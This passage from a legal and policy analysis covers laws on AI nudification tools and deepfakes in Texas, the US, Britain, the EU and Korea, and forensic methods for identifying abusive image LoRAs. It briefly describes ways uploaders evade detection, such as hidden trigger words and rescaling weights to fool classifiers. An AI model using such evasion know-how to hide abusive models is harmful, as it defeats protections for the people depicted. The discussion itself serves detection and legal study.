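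A second Texas statute, Senate Bill 441, is more useful to victims. It defines a "nudification application" as an AI application primarily designed and marketed to produce artificial intimate images. Since September 2025, the application's owner has been liable for damages to the person depicted if the owner knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person had not consented. Payment companies that recklessly process payments for such images are liable too. This extends legal pressure to the businesses whose demands led Civitai to delete its models of real people.

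Senate Bill 441 also gives developers a defence if prosecutors charge them with producing a deepfake that a user made with their software. Developers must have made users accept terms that forbid such pictures and have taken technical steps to prevent them. The bill's examples of these steps include removing illegal deepfakes from the training data, which an open-weight developer can do before release. The English defence lists no examples and requires *all* reasonable steps.

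The Texas Legislature has also drafted an offence that would apply even earlier, making it a felony to use a picture of a real child with the intent to train a model to produce CSAM. This would cover an identity LoRA trained entirely on innocent photographs, and prosecutors would not have to determine what the finished file contains.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That offence does not cover making an image in private or uploading a model that can make one. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill, would let victims sue people who make sexual deepfakes, share them, or hold them with intent to share. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) puts the standard damages at $150,000. Because the bill requires intent to share,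 it covers less possession than South Korea's ban does, and it has no rule on tools. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it had stalled in the House by November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

### What hosts have to do

Both British offences protect a host that stores a user's file without knowing what it is. Once the host knows that the file is, or contains, a forbidden generator, it must promptly remove the file or block access to it. The Act calls hosts internet service providers, but its definition includes anyone who provides a service over the internet, so it covers websites like Hugging Face. Neither offence requires hosts to search for illegal models, so a host could leave a LoRA called "Test model" online until somebody explained what it was.

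Even after receiving a notice, a host may not know whether the law covers a file. If a woman reports a LoRA of herself that its maker trained on holiday photographs, the host knows whom it depicts but may not know whether a reasonable person would consider it a sexual tool. Deleting it is safer, because the host loses only one file if it wrongly deletes the LoRA but risks prosecution if it leaves it up. Over time, hosts may therefore remove far more than the law requires.

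In the EU, the AI Act leaves the general rules on online intermediaries in place. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts quickly after finding out. But if a bare LoRA is not an AI system, its presence on a website does not breach Article 5 of the AI Act, and a victim who complains needs some other legal ground. A host that also runs models for its users is a provider of a system, and the Article 5 prohibition applies to that part of its business.

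American hosts have the strongest position. Minnesota's statute leaves Section 230 intact. That federal law generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and a host could argue that a LoRA is a user's post. The argument would be weaker for a website that runs the LoRA itself, because the website then helps create the picture.

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces the rule. Texas allows 72 hours for synthetic images. The federal definition of a covered platform, which National Law Review summarises, includes websites that mainly provide a forum for material from users, and Civitai's galleries of users' pictures seem to qualify. But the duty applies only to images, so a woman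 could have a sample image removed from a model's page within two days while the model that produced it stayed available for download.

The rules for Korean hosts have a similar gap. The filtering duty that the Constitutional Court upheld in October 2025 concerns sexual images and videos, and a host that scans uploads for known deepfakes will not detect a nudification model's weights.

### Four files under five rules

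Suppose four files appear on a public website: a general base model, a LoRA that improves nude anatomy, an identity LoRA trained on an adult woman's ordinary photographs, and an app that undresses whoever is in a picture. A private person downloads each file but has not yet run it. The table shows who would be liable for the file itself. Its last column applies the Korean possession clause, reworded to cover "a model that can produce sexual deepfakes" instead of the image.

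| File | England and Wales | EU | Minnesota (on hold) | Texas | Korean clause with "model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General base model | Probably nobody | Nobody | Uploader, if using it takes little skill | Nobody | Uploader, host and downloader |
| LoRA for nude anatomy | Uploader, if presented for use on real people; host once it knows | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | All three, if an add-on counts as a model |
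| Identity LoRA | Uploader, if the circumstances show a sexual purpose; host once it knows | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | All three, if an add-on counts as a model |
| Undressing app | Uploader; host once it knows | Uploader, if acting commercially | Uploader | Uploader, if that was the sole intent | All three |

The foreign laws treat only the app alike. Only England's law clearly covers the two LoRAs, because section 66I includes things that merely facilitate the creation of an image. Minnesota's exemption probably protects both LoRAs, since a user has to combine them with other software. Texas regulates "AI systems", and it is unclear there, as in the EU, whether an add-on alone counts as one.

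No foreign law in the table punishes the downloader, but the altered Korean clause always does, subject to the uncertainty about add-ons. The clause also criminalises anyone who knowingly keeps a base model and realises what it can do, including researchers and illustrators. A legislature could avoid that by limiting the clause to models adapted for undressing real people. It would then cover the app but not the base model. Whether it covered the LoRAs would depend on evidence about each one, much as it does in England.

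Even with that change, the clause would set the same three-year maximum for an uploader who gives an app to ten thousand strangers as for any one of those strangers. Korea avoids this problem for images by punishing distribution separately, and it would need an equivalent rule for models. The clause's references to viewing and buying also make little sense when applied to software. A person who views a model's weights does nothing wrong, and a person who pays a Telegram bot for a picture has not bought the bot's model.

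The law treats downloaders differently if the files concern a child. Tennessee would punish someone who knowingly keeps an app designed to make sexual images of children, and Britain will do so once section 46A is in force. It is less clear that either law covers an identity LoRA of a child, because the LoRA must have been designed or adapted to make abuse images, and training it on ordinary school photographs does not show that. The Texas offence, as drafted, would apply to someone who trained the LoRA intending it to make such images, but not to someone who only downloaded it.

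## How to show that a given model is a nudification tool

Suppose the police seize a computer that holds an image model and a LoRA, but no prompts, pictures or messages that reveal how the owner used them. Mai and colleagues use a very similar case to illustrate how hard tool offences may be to apply. Investigators can run the files to see what they produce, though doing so may itself be illegal. Proving what somebody made or adapted the files for is harder, and most of the foreign tool offences require this in some form. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in England or the United States that show how a court would infer this purpose when there is little other evidence.

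### Labels, training records and advertisements

The easiest evidence to get is the text that came with the file. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting website for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. In 21% of them, the training software had stored a detailed record, including how often each caption and trigger word appeared. (Users type a trigger word to call up what the LoRA has learned.) A record that paired a woman's name with sexual captions would be strong evidence of purpose. In another 45%, the software had stored little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word.

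Uploaders can delete or falsify these records. They can also train a LoRA to look harmless unless the user types an obscure trigger word. Only 22 of the 13,224 detailed records showed the full pattern of this trick, but someone hiding a LoRA's purpose is unlikely to leave a detailed record in it.

Advertisements can be more revealing, because suppliers have to tell potential customers what the product does. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes apps that look harmless in Apple's App Store but are advertised on other platforms as able to make nude images of people without their consent. An investigator who read only the store listing would miss this. An advertisement is evidence against the supplier, but it helps to convict someone who merely has the tool only if that person saw it.

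### Tests for known pictures and known people

Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. One common version adds noise to the picture and measures how accurately the model removes it, since models tend to do this better with pictures they were trained on. Mai and colleagues write that courts would need a very low rate of false positives, which existing methods do not consistently achieve. The methods work better on small LoRAs trained heavily on a few pictures, and many abusive LoRAs are of this kind.

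To show that a model was trained on a particular picture, investigators need to have the picture already. They might have it if they had seized a set of deepfakes from another member of the suspect's chat room. But if a student trained his LoRA on a classmate's holiday photographs, a match would prove only that he used lawful pictures.

Testing a model for a particular person may be more useful than testing it for a particular picture. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) add noise to about ten photographs of the person and compare how well the fine-tuned model and its base model remove the noise. If the fine-tuned model has learned what she looks like, its errors on her photographs should fall relative to the base model's. They also measure this difference on 100 pictures of subjects the model has not learned, and flag the person as learned if her results stand out from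 those.

In a test on models of 50 celebrities, the method was right 92% of the time. It found 94% of the models that had learned the person in question, and 90% of its positive results were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the models that had not learned the person. That error rate is far too high for a conviction based on the test alone, but the test could support other evidence.

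This method suits cases where a woman has complained and can supply photographs. Without a complaint, the police do not know whose face to test for, and most of the people targeted on 4chan were not celebrities. Even a positive result shows only that the LoRA can depict her, not that anyone trained it to depict her naked.

### Classifying a LoRA without making a picture

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) developed Gaussian probing for cases in which investigators cannot lawfully produce an image. The researchers load the LoRA into its base model and start the model on random noise without a prompt. As the model removes the noise over 30 steps, they record its activations, the numbers that its internal layers pass to one another, but never convert the final output into an image. They repeat this with fresh noise, up to 512 times per LoRA in their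 main test, and average the results. A simple classifier, trained on LoRAs whose content is known, then sorts the unknown LoRA into a category.

The researchers tested the method on CSAM LoRAs held by organisations authorised to have them. It identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary LoRAs for the first two models and 4.21% for Flux. For Flux it also flagged 1.90% of adult pornographic LoRAs, although some of those may have been trained on CSAM. The samples are small, so a method that detects only 85% of CSAM LoRAs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of identifying all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

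The result does not carry over easily to nudification. The categories were ordinary content, adult pornography and CSAM, so a LoRA for undressing classmates would fall into the same category as one that imitates commercial pornography. For CSAM, the content largely determines whether the LoRA is abusive, but for adults that depends on whether the person is real and has consented, and consent cannot be determined from a model's internal activations.

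Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute classify LoRAs without running the model. A LoRA adds products *BA* to the base model's weights. They calculate the direction in which each product pushes the model's output most strongly, and train a classifier on those directions. Because they could not lawfully experiment with CSAM, they used LoRAs of synthetic faces grouped by age. The classifier separated children, youths and adults almost perfectly, and it made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

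Birds are an easy test, however, because a classifier for nudification would have to separate abusive LoRAs from lawful explicit ones, which may look very similar. It might also fail on LoRAs made in an unfamiliar way. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), a study of LoRAs for language models, describes a classifier that was perfect on one training method but ranked cases exactly backwards on another.

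People who want to evade detection will also adapt. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a simpler classifier, which read the weights directly, relied partly on the size of the changes to the base model, which tend to be larger for explicit LoRAs. When they rescaled the LoRAs to remove this difference, the simpler classifier became much less accurate, while Gaussian probing stayed accurate. Africa and colleagues' method also withstood rescaling, but they found two other evasion techniques that worked moderately well. They withheld the details, which makes sense for a host, but the defence in a criminal trial would want to know how the test can go wrong.

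### Screening 100,000 uploads

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when abusive files are rare. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study that found over 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Suppose a host screens 100,000 LoRAs, of which 100 are abusive, with a method that catches all 100. None of these studies measured a false-positive rate for nudification LoRAs, so the first row of the table uses the Flux figure for CSAM, and the second uses a rate that roughly matches the Stable Diffusion results.

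| False-positive rate | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged | Share of flagged LoRAs that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

At 4.21%, a host that automatically deleted every flagged file would remove 42 ordinary LoRAs for each abusive one. Reviewing each flagged file for ten minutes instead would take one person about 18 weeks. This might be acceptable for a large company, but not for a volunteer archive.

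Proving that a method had reached the lowest rate in the table would also be hard, because researchers would need to test roughly 30,000 ordinary LoRAs without wrongly flagging any to be reasonably confident of it. Even the perfect score on 627 LoRAs is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 0.5%, or nearly 500 wrongly flagged files in this example.

In a criminal investigation, a positive result from the same test is stronger evidence if the police already have good reason to suspect a particular file. If half of the files suspected in this way were abusive, about 96% of those flagged would be abusive, even at the 4.21% false-positive rate. This doesn't hold if investigators test every file on the computer. A hobbyist with 200 lawful Flux LoRAs could expect about eight to be flagged by mistake. A prosecutor who showed the court only those eight would make an innocent collection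 look incriminating, so the police should always disclose how many files they tested.

### Querying the tool directly

The most direct test is to give the tool a photograph and see what comes back. This is often the only possible test for a service, because its model runs on someone else's server. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) ran this test on apps from Apple's and Google's stores. Of the 420 apps they found, 155 worked and let the user combine any face with any body. They tried four pairs of AI-generated pictures on each app, with each pair combining a clothed person's face and a nude body. The pairs covered a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

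In all, 109 apps (70%) produced all four nude face swaps, 30 refused all four, and 16 refused some but not others. Half of these 16 failed only on a picture of someone with dark skin, so an investigator who tried a single picture could easily have misjudged them. On Apple's store, 80% of the apps complied every time, compared with 59% on Google's. Google requires apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, and Apple has no equivalent rule, which may explain the difference.

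None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudification, and neither the advertised uses nor the terms of service predicted which apps would comply. The audit therefore shows what the apps can do but gives little evidence of what their developers intended. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports Zeng's view that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this use and that neither the developers nor the stores take the necessary precautions. Those failures would amount to negligence rather than a plan to sell nudification.

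Such a test is therefore most useful where liability depends on whether the supplier had adequate safeguards, as it does under the EU's rule and the English defence. It is less useful under a law like Texas's, which requires proof of the developer's sole intent. If the model comes from a seized computer, its compliance with a test request proves even less about the supplier, because the owner may have removed a safeguard after downloading it.

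### Files that are harmful only in combination

All these tests are harder to interpret when the ability to undress someone is spread over several files. Suppose the seized computer holds a general inpainting model whose developer filtered nudity out of the training data, and a LoRA labelled as an aid for drawing anatomy. Used separately, the inpainting model replaces clothes with other clothes or a blur, and the LoRA produces nothing. Together they turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude.

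An investigator cannot determine which file is "the tool" by removing one at a time and repeating the test. Suppose the inpainting model and the LoRA together succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, the inpainting model alone succeeded in two, and the LoRA alone in none. The LoRA would appear responsible for almost the whole effect and the inpainting model for all of it, because the high success rate depends on both.

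Research that Mai and colleagues cite suggests that a model's ability to combine two things depends on the product of its abilities at each. In a simplified example, a model that gets the pose right 90% of the time and the anatomy right 10% of the time would get both right 9% of the time. Raising the anatomy rate to 90% would raise the combined rate to 81%. A modest-looking add-on could therefore make a large difference with one base model and almost none with another.

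Suriyakumar and colleagues define the task of Gaussian probing as detecting whether somebody trained a LoRA directly on a harmful category, and they exclude combinations of LoRAs and merged models. A host that screens each upload separately will also miss files that become harmful only when a user loads them together. On a seized computer, the best evidence that the owner combined two such files would be a saved project that loads both, or a checkpoint into which the owner had merged them. Their presence in the same folder does not show that the owner combined them.

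### What a fine-tuned model adds to its base

According to Mai and colleagues, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed that liability for a fine-tuned model should depend on whether it has a harmful capability that its base model lacks. To apply this test to nudification, an investigator could give both models the same photographs and instructions and count how often each produces a realistic nude. If the base model succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts and the fine-tuned model in 85, fine-tuning would have added most of the capability.

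This comparison protects many people who deserve protection, such as someone who publishes a watercolour LoRA for a base model that can already undress people. The LoRA does not make anyone more able to do that, but a law against any model "that can produce sexual deepfakes" might still apply to the LoRA and base model together.

The proposal works badly against people who fine-tune a capable base model. Suppose a newer base model already succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and someone adapts it to undress classmates and advertises it for that. If the adapted model succeeds 95 times, the fine-tuning has added almost nothing, although its maker's purpose and advertising are as bad as before. As base models improve, fewer fine-tuners would be liable. The test also can't be applied to the base model's developer, since there is no earlier model to compare the base model with.

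The choice of base model for the comparison matters too. Many explicit models are adaptations of adaptations, and a model may add a great deal to the original base but little to its immediate parent. If courts compared each model only with its parent, people could evade the test by publishing a nudification model in several small steps. Comparing it with the original base would solve that problem, but courts might then blame the last person in the chain for everyone else's work.

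Identity LoRAs raise a different difficulty, because the capability they add doesn't show what they are for. A base model usually can't depict a private individual from her name alone, so a widower's LoRA of his wife adds as much capability as a student's LoRA of a classmate.

The added-capability test is therefore better as a defence than as a definition of the offence. Fine-tuners who could show that they had added no relevant capability would have a good defence to a charge based on capability alone. That defence should not protect someone who deliberately markets a model for undressing people.

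### When the test itself is illegal

An investigator would have to generate a nude of a woman to find out whether an identity LoRA can produce one. The image would be a new sexual deepfake of her, even if only a few people in a laboratory saw it. The audit of face-swap apps avoided this problem by using invented people, but an identity LoRA is useful evidence because it depicts a specific person.

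Testing is harder for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Suriyakumar and colleagues write that even an unsuccessful attempt to generate it is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States. Researchers therefore test their detectors on substitutes, such as children's ages or adult nudity, and can't be sure that good results on these will hold for CSAM.

Section 111 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence" that lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM. Mai and colleagues report that the defence also covers intimate images of adults, but that it was not yet operational in November 2026. Once it is, authorised organisations could run a suspected generator and check whether methods developed on substitutes also work on illegal material. These checks could produce the error rates for real cases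 that courts now lack.

The defence doesn't remove the harm to a woman or child whose likeness a tester uses, so methods that produce no picture will still be better where they are reliable enough. If the government approves only a few organisations, defendants may also struggle to find an independent expert who can lawfully repeat a test.

The United States has no comparable exemption. Daffalla and colleagues want one for good-faith tests with AI-generated nudes, because companies may otherwise be afraid to run them. An audit like theirs would probably be lawful in South Korea today, because Article 14-2 does not cover pictures of invented people. But Huh Young's bill against realistic sexual images of fictional people, read literally, would make the audit's test pictures illegal unless lawmakers added an exception.

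### What downloaders and hosts can know

Even a perfect test of a file would not prove that its owner knew what it was. A person who downloads a LoRA called "Test model" sees a name, perhaps a trigger word, and the pictures the uploader chose to show. Few downloaders could run Gaussian probing, which requires a collection of LoRAs whose content is already known. If the police needed a specialist laboratory to identify the file, that would support the owner's claim not to have known.

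Prosecutors would have to prove knowledge from other evidence, such as the page where the owner downloaded the file, the search that led there, or the prompts the owner typed. With the seized computer that held no prompts or messages, a prosecution under a Korean-style possession offence that required knowledge would often fail, even if the file was plainly abusive.

Hosts can run the tests, but doing so may expose them to liability. British hosts become liable only if they know about a forbidden generator and fail to act promptly. Screening uploads will produce thousands of flags, most of them false, and a prosecutor may later argue that one of them gave the host this knowledge. Hosts can avoid that risk by not screening. Legislators who want hosts to screen should therefore specify that an automated flag alone does not count as knowledge, and give hosts a reasonable time to review each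 flag.

Hosts could trust the tests more when a woman reports a particular model. She can provide ordinary photographs of herself, and the host can run an identity test on that one file instead of searching 100,000. A positive result is much more likely to be correct because she had a reason to suspect that file. The host could then remove it while asking the uploader for proof of her consent.
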